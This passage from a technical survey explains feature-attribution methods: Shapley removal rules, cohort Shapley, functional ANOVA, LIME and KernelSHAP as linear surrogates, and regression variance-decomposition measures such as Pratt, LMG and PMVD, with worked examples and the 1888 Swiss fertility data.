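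Kumar and colleagues criticize both rules and call the choice a "catch-22". They object to marginal removal because it makes the model extrapolate, and they show that conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. If we add a third column to the linear example that is an exact copy of x2, the predictions stay the same, but the conditional scores at (1, −1) change from 4 and −2 to about 4.17, −1.08 and −1.08. The scores of x2 and its copy total about −2.17 instead of −2, and the score of x1 changes too. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores because one of them included a redundant column.

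Frye and colleagues proposed one remedy, which is to add causes before their effects when averaging over orders. A copy made from x2 would then score zero. This requires knowing which feature is the cause. The related method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives the marginal scores if a hidden common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional scores if the two features cause each other.

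Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, reply that the problem is not specific to Shapley values, because when features are strongly correlated, linear regressions with different coefficients can also predict equally well. They recommend marginal removal for describing a model's formula and conditional removal for describing which information its predictions depend on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still lists sensitivity to feature correlations among the important limitations of Shapley-based scores.

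### Estimating conditional averages

Marginal removal needs only the model and a sample of cases, but conditional removal also needs the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones, which the data rarely provide. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few other people in any data set have exactly that height, so the average over matching cases may include only the person whose prediction is being explained.

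Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of the explained values occurs elsewhere in the data, learning any one feature identifies the case, and v jumps from the average prediction to f(x). The first feature in each order therefore receives the whole difference, and averaging over orders gives all features equal scores, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose.

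Other estimates rely on a second model. Assuming a normal distribution gives exact formulas, like those used for the linear example, but causes large errors if the assumption is wrong. A generative model can learn to produce plausible values for the missing features. A surrogate can learn to reproduce f's predictions while random sets of features are hidden, so it learns to estimate the conditional average directly. Frye and colleagues tried both and found the surrogate more accurate. The survey describes these two approaches as the most promising, but notes that nobody knows the true conditional averages outside simulated data, so errors are hard to measure. An odd conditional score may come from the model being explained or from the second model.

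### Holding the others fixed

Neither removal rule fully matches the usual reading of a regression coefficient, as the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. In the linear example, three different calculations describe what x2 = −1 adds to the prediction:

| Calculation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal, in either order | 1·(−1 − 0) | −1 |
| Conditional removal, when x1 is already known | 1·(−1 − 0.5) | −1.5 |
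| Conditional removal, when x1 is unknown | 2.5·(−1 − 0) | −2.5 |

The first two rows use the regression coefficient of x2, which is 1. Marginal removal multiplies it by the difference between x2 and its overall mean, and conditional removal by the difference between x2 and its expected value given x1 = 1. The last row does not hold x1 fixed, because its coefficient, 2.5, is the slope of a regression on x2 alone. The conditional Shapley value of −2 is the average of −1.5 and −2.5, so it mixes a comparison that holds x1 fixed with one that does not.

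Marginal removal holds x1 fixed only in constructed inputs, which can combine x1 with values of x2 that never occur with it. Regression instead estimates the coefficient of x2 from real cases, using the part of x2 that x1 does not predict, x2 − 0.5·x1. This amounts to comparing cases that are alike in x1 and differ in x2.

As the correlation rises, fewer such comparisons are available, and regression output shows this. With two features, correlation multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 50 for 0.99. If the features are identical, the data do not determine the coefficients at all. Both removal rules still return definite scores in that case, without any indication of this problem. Marginal removal bases its scores on the model's behaviour where there are no data, and conditional removal divides the attribution equally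 between the features.

### Cohort Shapley

In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler argue that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on inputs unlike any real case. Their method, cohort Shapley, uses only observed cases. For each feature, the analyst first decides which values count as similar to the explained case's value. The cohort for a set of features S then contains all cases similar to the explained case on every feature in S, and v(S) is the cohort's average prediction. When S is empty, the cohort is the whole data set. Adding features narrows the cohort, but it is never empty because it always includes the explained case.

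An example from the paper has three features that are each 0 or 1, and a model x1 − 2·x2 that ignores x3. The input being explained is (0, 0, 0). If the data contain all eight combinations equally often, the cohort Shapley values are −0.5, 1 and 0. If the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, the values become about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The unused feature x3 now has a small score because knowing that x3 = 0 rules out x1 and x2 both being 1.

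Mase and colleagues want unused features to receive credit because their main application is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and its developers did not use race as an input. Cohort Shapley needs only the predictions, so it can measure how strongly they are associated with race for each defendant. It can also analyze the program's errors. None of the seven other methods in the paper's comparison can do either analysis without access to the model.

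Cohort Shapley estimates a form of conditional removal, so its scores also depend on the list of features. The analyst must also choose what counts as similar. A strict rule shrinks the cohorts to a single case, so that all features score alike, while a loose rule admits cases that differ noticeably from the one being explained. The time needed to compute exact values grows exponentially with the number of features.

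### Functional ANOVA for dependent features

Conditional removal produced an interaction of 1 in a model that is a plain sum. The generalised functional ANOVA avoids this by defining its terms with a condition instead of a removal rule. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller group of its own features, so an interaction contains only what the main effects cannot express. This condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, goes back to Charles Stone's 1994 work, and Giles Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007.

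In the linear example, the terms 3·x1 and x2 with no interaction meet the condition, so dividing interactions equally gives 3 and −1, the same as marginal removal. The product x1·x2 is different when its features have the distribution from the linear example, with correlation 0.5. The features then tend to have the same sign, so their product is usually large when either one is far from zero. Part of the product can therefore be written as main effects, 0.4·(x1² − 1) and 0.4·(x2² − 1), which are 1.2 and 3.2 at (2, 3). Subtracting these and the constant, 0.5, from the product, 6, leaves an interaction of 1.1.

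| Model and input | Marginal removal | Conditional removal | Generalised functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x1 + x2 at (1, −1) | 3 and −1 | 4 and −2 | 3 and −1 |
| 3·x1 at (1, −1) | 3 and 0 | 3.75 and −0.75 | 3 and 0 |
| x1·x2 at (2, 3) | 2.75 and 2.75 | 1.5 and 4 | 1.75 and 3.75 |

The generalised version therefore accounts for correlation without crediting the unused feature. For years, mathematicians had shown when its terms exist but had no general formula for them. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) supply one for features with a limited number of categories. They build each term from functions that equal 1, −1 or 0, divided by the probability of the feature values in question.

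An example with two features, each 0 or 1, shows why this works. The interaction function is 1/p when the features are equal and −1/p when they differ, where p is the probability of that combination of values. Averaging the product of this function and any function of x1 weights each combination by p, which cancels the 1/p. Each value of x1 then contributes one positive and one negative term of the same size, so the average is zero, as the condition requires. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the model's actual terms. An ordinary computer can do this exactly for up to about 10,000 combinations. For larger problems, Ferrere and colleagues use only the combinations that occur in the data.

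The cancellation works only if both values of x2 are possible for each value of x1. When some combinations never occur, the decomposition is not unique, just as regression coefficients are not unique when features are identical. Ferrere and colleagues then favour the version with the simplest terms, a convention that doesn't follow from the data.

A second paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), extends the formula to continuous features, with polynomials in place of the values 1, −1 and 0. On several real data sets, main effects and pairwise interactions captured most of the variation in the predictions, and the importance rankings largely matched those from SHAP. The theorem assumes that the features lie within a box and that their density is above some positive minimum everywhere in it. This excludes data in which some combinations of feature values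 within the box are impossible, so for continuous features the new formula does not cover the cases that started the dispute over marginal removal.

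## Scores as coefficients of a fitted linear approximation

LIME and KernelSHAP are the attribution methods closest to regression because their scores are regression coefficients. Both methods switch parts of the input on and off, record the model's predictions, and fit a linear model, called the surrogate, to the results.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues explain a single prediction as follows:

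1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Each part has a switch, z_j. At 1 the part stays as it is, and at 0 the word disappears or the patch turns grey.
2. Draw many on/off patterns by choosing at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on the altered input for each pattern and record the prediction.
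4. Give each pattern the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Use a lasso to select a small number of parts, then fit a weighted linear regression of the predictions on their switches.

In 2016, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 patterns. For an image network, it took about ten minutes per prediction.

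The switches limit what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The colour of the whole photograph determines the label, so no list of patches can explain it.

### Differences from regression on data

| | Regression on data | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The outcome Y | The model's prediction |
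| Regressors | Feature values | On/off switches |
| Cases | Observations | Inputs that the method constructs |
| Weights | Usually equal, or based on how precise each observation is | Set by the method |
| Residuals | Noise, plus any misfit | Misfit only |

If every part has one fixed replacement, the misfit comes entirely from interactions between parts. Each part is either kept or replaced, and a straight line can always pass through two points, however curved the model is between them. In variants that use the features' own values, curvature also contributes to the misfit. In either case, the residuals do not shrink with more queries, and a standard error that treats them as noise does not describe uncertainty about the world.

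The method also controls the switches, so those of two correlated features can vary independently even though the features themselves rarely do.

### Weights and the product example

The product example, g = x1·x2 at (2, 3) with reference (0, 0), has four patterns. A simplified version of LIME's weighting starts at 1 and multiplies by w for each feature switched off:

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Weight |
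|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 6 | 1 |
| on | off | 0 | w |
| off | on | 0 | w |
| off | off | 0 | w² |

With these weights the two switches are uncorrelated, so the slope for x1 is the weighted average prediction with x1 on minus the weighted average with x1 off. With x1 on, the predictions are 6 with weight 1 and 0 with weight w, so their weighted average is 6/(1 + w). With x1 off, the prediction is always 0. The slope is therefore 6/(1 + w), and x2 has the same slope by symmetry.

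| w | Each slope | Constant | Surrogate's prediction at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −2.67 | 5.33 |
| 0.1 | 5.45 | −4.96 | 5.95 |
| approaching 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 |

As w approaches 0, each slope depends only on the difference between the output for the full input and the output with one feature off. Occlusion measures the same difference and also gives each feature a score of 6. As w becomes very large, each slope approaches 0, the effect of adding one feature to the reference. The surrogate predicts the explained input more accurately as w falls, but the sum of the two slopes rises from 6 to 12.

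At w = 1, the slopes equal the Shapley values only when no more than two features interact. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the desk affects the output only when the lamp and the book are both on, which is one of the four combinations of those two switches. With w = 1, the desk and the lamp therefore score 2/4 = 0.5 each and the book scores 3.5, whereas the Shapley values are about 0.67, 0.67 and 3.67. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that LIME's usual weights and KernelSHAP's divide nonlinear effects differently. The linear example has no interactions, so its scores with a zero reference are 3 and −1 for every w.

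### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make this regression return Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses their answer:

1. Draw on/off patterns. Each pattern corresponds to the set S of features that are on.
2. Estimate v(S), usually by marginal removal.
3. Give a pattern with s of the d features on the weight μ(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s)·s·(d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of patterns of that size.
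4. Fit a linear model whose constant equals v(∅) and whose slopes add up to v of all features minus v(∅).

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full patterns, which has the same effect as the two constraints in step 4. With four features, a pattern with one or three features on has a weight of 1/4, and a pattern with two on has a weight of 1/8. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are switched off, whereas these weights rise again for nearly empty patterns.

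In the product example, the constant must be 0 and the slopes b1 and b2 must add up to 6. The two remaining patterns each have one feature on and a prediction of 0. They have equal weights, so the regression minimises b1² + b2². The solution is b1 = b2 = 3, which matches the Shapley values.

The general proof compares two features, j and i. At the constrained minimum, the derivatives of the weighted squared error with respect to all slopes are equal. Subtracting the condition for i from the condition for j gives

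((d − 1)/d)·(b_j − b_i) = Σ μ(|T| + 1)·[v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T ∪ {i})], summed over all groups T that contain neither feature

The factor (d − 1)/d is the total weight of the patterns with j on and i off. Subtracting the Shapley formula for i from the one for j gives

φ_j − φ_i = Σ [|T|!·(d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!]·[v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T ∪ {i})]

Substituting the formula for μ and dividing by (d − 1)/d turns the first sum into the second. The difference between any two slopes therefore equals the difference between the corresponding Shapley values. Because the constraint also gives the slopes and the Shapley values the same total, each slope equals its corresponding Shapley value.

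*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives a shorter proof. The regression solution and the Shapley values are both linear in v, so it is enough to check that they agree on games in which one group is worth 1 and every other group is worth 0. While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee found that econometricians already had an equivalent result.

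Under the same constraints, any weights that depend only on the number of features switched on would satisfy three of Shapley's axioms. The exact formula is needed for the null player axiom, which requires that a feature that adds nothing scores zero. Suppose the product model has a third feature that it ignores. When d = 3, KernelSHAP gives equal weight to patterns with one feature on and patterns with two, and the scores are 3, 3 and 0. If patterns with two features on had twice the weight of those with one, the scores would be about 3.33, 3.33 and −0.67.

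With many features, the software can query only a sample of the patterns. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that the method sets the distribution of the patterns, so the averages of the switches and of their products can be calculated exactly. Only the part of the regression that involves the predictions needs estimating. They also adapt the regression to SAGE.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

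LIME works differently on tables of numbers. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default software, which divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. The software constructs an input by picking a random bin for each feature and drawing a value within that bin. A feature's switch is on if this value falls in the same bin as the feature's value in the input being explained. The weighting matches the simplified version above, with w = exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. By default ν grows with the number of features, and with 20 features w is above 0.95.

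Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of constructed inputs grows, and they give formulas for those values. When w is close to 1, a feature's score is approximately the average prediction with the feature in its explained bin, minus the average with it in the other bins. For a linear model with coefficients β_j, the result holds for any width:

score of x_j = β_j · (mean of x_j in the explained bin − average of its means in the other bins)

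This is a contribution relative to the other bins. In the linear example, each feature's four bins have means of about −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. If LIME's draws matched these means, the scores at (1, −1) would be about 5.1 and −1.7, compared with contributions of 3 and −1 relative to the mean. The correlation has no effect because LIME draws each feature separately. The input (3, −1) would receive the same scores as (1, −1) because 1 and 3 are both in the top bin, even though the contribution of x1 relative to the mean rises from 3 to 9.

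The number of bins can therefore determine whether a feature appears to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model's prediction for an input near the centre of ten uniformly distributed features. With four bins, the scores were clearly different from zero, but with five they were all close to zero, because a feature's mean in the middle bin equals the average of its means in the other four. They consider this a flaw. Scores near zero are defensible as contributions relative to the mean, since a value at the centre of its distribution should contribute almost nothing, but their dependence on the number of bins is not. For nonlinear models, changing the width can reverse the sign of a score.

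In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version that measures distance by the feature values themselves. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, the scores at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation. They advise against putting much weight on the size of the coefficients.

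Similar analyses connect LIME to other scores. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's score for an image patch in a smooth model resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) examines a text model that uses attention, a mechanism that assigns each word a weight. LIME's scores for this model are approximately those weights, rescaled and shifted, but they can also reflect later stages of the model canceling a word's influence.

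### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea of a surrogate to methods that do not openly fit one. In their framework, a method chooses a neighbourhood, which is a distribution of altered inputs around the explained one, and a loss, which measures the mismatch between the model and a linear surrogate. The scores are the coefficients that minimise the average loss. They prove that eight methods fit this description:

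| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Input plus normal noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Input plus normal noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a random number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
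| LIME | Random features set to zero, with LIME's weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One random feature set to zero | Squared error |

Gradient matching minimises the squared distance between the model's slopes and the surrogate's. A linear surrogate has the same slopes everywhere, so the best choice is the model's average slope over the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood consists of noisy copies of the input, that average is SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the slopes are taken with respect to a multiplier on each feature, so the average is x_j times the model's mean slope in feature j along the line from zero to the input.

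C-LIME fits predictions instead of slopes, but on average it gives the same result as SmoothGrad. This follows from Stein's lemma: for normal noise, the average product of the prediction and the noise equals the noise variance times the average slope.

The on/off methods match this description less closely. Occlusion matches it only if the surrogate approximates the change in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. The surrogate also has no constant term, which changes the LIME slopes in the product example from 6/(1 + w) to 6/(2 + w). As w approaches 0, these slopes approach 3 instead of 6.

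### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the allowed type G can have over all inputs. An explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood still has an error of at least d(f, G) at some point in another neighbourhood. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation is least accurate and construct a neighbourhood that reaches from the explained input to that point.

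In the product example, every linear model is off by at least 1.5 at one or more corners of the rectangle between (0, 0) and (2, 3). The surrogate with w = 1 achieves this minimum and is off by exactly 1.5 at all four corners. The tangent plane at (2, 3), 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6, is almost exact near (2, 3) but predicts −6 at (0, 0), where the model gives 0.

The second neighbourhood in the theorem may be one that no user cares about. In practice, the theorem means that the "best" explanation is undefined until the user chooses a neighbourhood. If the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and one surrogate can match it everywhere.

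### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues use that special case as a test, requiring that a method be able to return the coefficients of a linear model. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each coefficient times the feature's value. In the linear example, the first three give 3 and 1, and the other five give 3 and −1.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that add noise for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary features. However, the test by design favours methods that report slopes over those that report contributions.

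Another of their arguments also applies to contributions. Suppose a model computes sin(x), the input being explained is x = π, and the reference is x = 0. The prediction is 0 at both points, so an on/off method finds no effect, even though the model's output rises to 1 between them.

### Experiments

Han and colleagues tested seven of the methods on two data sets. One had 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features. The other had 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each data set they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained 100 predictions per model.

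The scores from standard software were closest to those from the matching version of the framework. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the other five methods gave scores similar to one another. On the linear regression, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the coefficients, and the other five gave the coefficients times the feature values, as predicted.

A further test changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved, with less movement indicating a better ranking. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when normally distributed noise was added. The way a benchmark alters the inputs can therefore be enough to favour one group of methods.

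The networks were only slightly more accurate than the regressions. On the life-expectancy data, the mean squared error was about 0.000098 for the linear regression and 0.000081 to 0.000082 for the networks. On the credit data, accuracy was 74% for logistic regression and 75% for each network. The networks may have been nearly linear, in which case methods within each group would agree anyway, so the experiments are weak evidence about strongly nonlinear models.

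### Methods that do not fit

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fall outside the framework because they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, which a surrogate fitted to the function alone could not do. Lundberg and Lee still count both as additive methods, like LIME and KernelSHAP, because their definition requires only that the scores be the coefficients of a linear function of switches. A method can meet this definition even if that linear function matches the model only when the switches are all on or all off.

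Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an internal layer to highlight regions of an image, and its relatives Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad. They cite theoretical work that found that the scores of such methods do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. They exclude guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which change how signals pass backwards through a network, for the same reason. They also exclude methods that report only the absolute values of slopes, because these cannot recover a negative coefficient.

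### Attribution to training data and model components

The objects with switches need not be features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the same techniques serve to attribute a model's behaviour to its training data or to its internal components, such as individual neurons. Their examples include the following:

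| Technique | Features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fitted linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

To fit a datamodel, the analyst trains a new model on each of a number of subsets of the training cases and records its output for one test input. The analyst then fits a linear regression of these outputs on binary variables that indicate which cases were in each subset. Each training case's score is its coefficient in this regression. *FW-Shapley* (2025) proves that weighted Shapley values, a generalisation of ordinary Shapley values, solve a weighted least-squares problem, whether the items being scored are features or training cases.

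The regressions differ in what a switch does. A training case can be left out entirely, so datamodels need no reference value, but a missing feature or an altered component always needs a substitute, and the result depends on the choice of substitute. Datamodels also take more computation, because each pattern of training cases requires a complete training run, while each pattern of features requires only one or more queries to a finished model. Training usually involves random choices, so retraining on the same cases can change the output. The residuals of a datamodel then include real noise, as in ordinary regression.

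Gradient methods have less in common across the three uses. The gradient of a prediction with respect to a feature describes the effect of a small change to the input. GradDot takes the dot product of two gradients with respect to the model's parameters, one for a training case and one for the test case. A high score means that a training step on the training case would also tend to reduce the error on the test case. TracIn, which Zhang and colleagues place beside Integrated Gradients, adds up these products over the steps of training. The model passed through those steps, whereas the analyst chose the straight line used in Integrated Gradients.

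## Dividing explained variance among features

The predictions in the linear example, 3·x1 + x2 with correlation 0.5, have a variance of 13, of which 3 comes from the correlation between the features. Statisticians have argued for more than sixty years about how to divide such a total among the features, which they call regressors.

For any linear model, the variance of the predictions is

Var(f) = Σ β_j²·Var(x_j) + 2·Σ β_j·β_k·Cov(x_j, x_k)

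where the second sum runs over all pairs of regressors. Cov is the covariance, or the correlation times the two standard deviations. R² is Var(f) divided by the variance of Y, so a rule that divides one also divides the other. If the regressors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero, each regressor accounts for β_j²·Var(x_j), and all the measures in the table below agree. With correlated regressors, each covariance term belongs to a pair, and nothing in the formula indicates how to split it. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, considers it "safe to predict" that statisticians will never agree on a single division.

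The table shows what the main proposals give for the linear example, the same model with a correlation of −0.5, and the model 3·x1, which ignores x2. Each cell gives the values for x1 and x2 in units of variance.

| Measure | 3·x1 + x2, correlation 0.5 | 3·x1 + x2, correlation −0.5 | 3·x1, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 9 and 0 |
| Alone | 12.25 and 6.25 | 6.25 and 0.25 | 9 and 2.25 |
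| Added last | 6.75 and 0.75 | 6.75 and 0.75 | 6.75 and 0 |
| Pratt | 10.5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and −0.5 | 9 and 0 |
| LMG | 9.5 and 3.5 | 6.5 and 0.5 | 7.875 and 1.125 |
| PMVD | 11.7 and 1.3 | 6.3 and 0.7 | 9 and 0 |
| Variance to divide | 13 | 7 | 9 |

### Measures that do not add up to the total

The squared standardised coefficient is β_j²·Var(x_j)/Var(Y). In the linear example, the numerators are 9 and 1, which leaves 3 of the 13 units of variance unassigned. When the correlation is −0.5, the numerators are still 9 and 1, but their sum exceeds the 7 units available. The measure also multiplies the square of a coefficient that describes a change in x1 with x2 held fixed by the variance of x1 across all cases. That variance is 1, but it is only 0.75 among cases with the same x2.

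The variance a regressor explains *alone* is what it explains in a regression without the others. The slopes of those regressions are 3.5 and 2.5, and the variances explained are their squares, 12.25 and 6.25. This measure is easy to interpret as how well one feature predicts the outcome when nothing else is known. But it counts shared variance once for each regressor that shares it, so the total here is 18.5.

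The variance *added last* is the rise in explained variance from adding a regressor to a model that already contains all the others. For x1 this is 13 − 6.25 = 6.75. It ranks regressors in the same order as the t-statistics (each coefficient divided by its standard error) in ordinary regression output. It leaves out the explained variance that the regressors share, which can be nearly all of it when they are strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.99, x1 would add 0.18 and x2 would add 0.02, out of an explained variance of 15.94.

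Commonality analysis reports the shared part separately instead of dividing it. In the linear example, 6.75 is unique to x1, 0.75 is unique to x2, and 5.5 is common to both. This description is the most complete, but it requires 2^d − 1 numbers for d regressors, or 1,023 for ten. The common part can also be negative. With a correlation of −0.5, the total explained variance is 7 and the unique parts sum to 7.5, so the common part is −0.5. This happens because each regressor explains more alongside the other than alone, as with suppressor variables.

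### Pratt's measure

In 1960, Hoffman proposed multiplying each standardised coefficient by the regressor's correlation with the outcome. In units of variance, this product is β_j·Cov(x_j, Y), which is 3·3.5 = 10.5 for the first regressor and 1·2.5 = 2.5 for the second. These values always add up to the explained variance, because each regressor receives half of every covariance term that involves it.

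The measure is named after John Pratt, who showed in 1987 that it is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Under one axiom, rewriting a group of regressors as an equivalent set of linear combinations must not change the group's total. For example, replacing a husband's and a wife's incomes with their sum and difference must leave the couple's joint share the same. Grömping finds this axiom less compelling than it sounds, because the rewriting also changes how the individual variables correlate with those outside the group.

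The main objection to Pratt's measure is that its values can be negative. With a correlation of −0.5, x2 receives −0.5, although it has a positive coefficient and improves the predictions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) raises the same objection to another measure that can be negative, because a feature that the function ignores scores zero and so ranks above a feature that the function uses but that has a negative score. Present-day advocates of Pratt's measure say that the analyst should find the cause of a negative value before drawing conclusions about importance.

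### Averaging over orders

Analysts can also add the regressors to a model one at a time and record how much each one increases the explained variance. If x1 enters first, it explains 12.25 and x2 adds 0.75. If x2 enters first, it explains 6.25 and x1 adds 6.75. The LMG measure averages each regressor's contribution over all orders, so x1 receives (12.25 + 6.75)/2 = 9.5 and x2 receives (6.25 + 0.75)/2 = 3.5. No value can be negative, because adding a regressor never lowers the explained variance.

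LMG is the Shapley value when v(S) is the variance explained by a regression on the features in S. Researchers in several fields invented it independently. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) proposed it in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* to deal with correlated features, which can make useful features appear to contribute negatively to R². Market researchers call it Shapley value regression.

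Pratt's measure is also a Shapley value, but its v(S) differs from LMG's. Owen and Prieur note that if v(S) is the variance of the sum of the variables in S, each variable's Shapley value is its covariance with the full sum. For the terms 3·x1 and x2, v({1}) = 9, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 13, so the Shapley values are 10.5 and 2.5. Pratt's measure thus keeps the full model's coefficients and sets missing features to their means, which is marginal removal. LMG fits a new regression for each set, so the dispute between the two measures is an older form of the dispute over removal rules.

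For two regressors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), gives the formula

LMG share of x1 = β1² + ρ·β1·β2 + (ρ²/2)·(β2² − β1²)

The first two terms are Pratt's measure. The last term moves variance from the regressor with the larger squared coefficient to the other. In the linear example, it moves 1 unit from x1 to x2.

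Dominance analysis, which Budescu introduced in 1993, reports the LMG shares and compares pairs of regressors. One regressor *completely* dominates another if it adds more explained variance to every possible set of the remaining regressors. *General* dominance is weaker and requires only a larger LMG share. Budescu argued that a measure of importance should reflect both what a regressor explains alone and what it adds to other regressors. Grömping doubts that the most detailed comparisons are worth the effort and suggests working on a better model instead.

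LMG requires a regression for every set of regressors. Relative weights, a method Johnson published in 2000, approximate it in three steps:

1. Replace the standardised regressors with the set of uncorrelated variables that lies closest to them.
2. Regress the outcome on the new variables. They are uncorrelated, so their explained variances add up. In the linear example these are 9.96 and 3.04.
3. Pass each explained variance back to the original regressors in proportion to their squared correlations with the new variable. Here each regressor has a squared correlation of 0.933 with its own replacement and 0.067 with the other one, so x1 receives 0.933·9.96 + 0.067·3.04 = 9.5.

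With two regressors the result always equals LMG, and with more it is often close. Some statisticians still reject the method as theoretically flawed. Grömping recommends it when LMG would take too long to compute.

### Credit for a zero coefficient

In the model 3·x1, LMG gives x2 a share of 1.125 out of 9, although its coefficient is zero. Feldman considered such a regressor spurious and designed PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition) to give it a share of zero. PMVD also averages over orders, but it gives more weight to those in which the early regressors leave little variance for the later ones to explain. With two regressors, the weight of an order is proportional to 1 divided by what the second regressor adds. In the linear example, x2 adds 0.75 after x1, and x1 adds 6.75 after x2, so the two orders get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and x1 receives 0.9·12.25 + 0.1·6.75 = 11.7.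 As a regressor's coefficient approaches zero, all the weight moves to orders in which that regressor comes last and adds nothing.

For prediction, Feldman's requirement makes sense, because x2 adds nothing once x1 is known. Grömping argues that it fails when the question is about causes. Suppose exercise lowers blood pressure only by reducing body weight. In a regression on both, exercise has a coefficient of zero, but a doctor would be wrong to call it unimportant. If clothing size, which is a result of body weight, replaced exercise in the regression, zero would be the right share. The regression can look the same in both cases. On this view, giving some credit to every correlated regressor, as LMG does, is a reasonable precaution for an analyst who does not know the causal structure. It is still a compromise, since LMG also gives credit to clothing size, which should get none.

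LMG and PMVD also behave differently as regressors become nearly identical. As the correlation in the linear example approaches 1, the explained variance approaches 16. LMG then gives each feature 8, whereas PMVD gives them 14.4 and 1.6. PMVD's split depends on the coefficients, which the data can hardly determine when the regressors are so similar. In Grömping's simulations with four regressors, PMVD estimates varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG estimates when correlations were positive. The PMVD estimates varied very little, however, for regressors with a true coefficient of zero.

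### Swiss fertility in 1888

Grömping compares the measures on data from 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. A linear regression on five variables explains 50.2% of the variance in a fertility index. Two of the variables are the percentage of army draftees with more than the minimum level of education and the percentage with the best mark in an army examination. The table gives their shares as percentages of each measure's total.

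| Measure | Education | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| Squared standardised coefficient | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Alone | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Added last | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| Pratt | 59.2 | 25.3 |
| LMG | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Relative weights | 47.7 | 36.1 |
| PMVD | 64.0 | 23.5 |

Every measure ranks education first, but examination results are almost as important under some measures and much less important under others. Shares based on a single order of entry vary even more. The examination variable receives 72.5% in an order where it enters before education and 2.6% in the reverse order. The shares also depend on the form of the model. Adding squared terms for two other variables, the percentages of Catholics and of men in agricultural work, raised R² by more than ten percentage points and gave those variables much larger shares.

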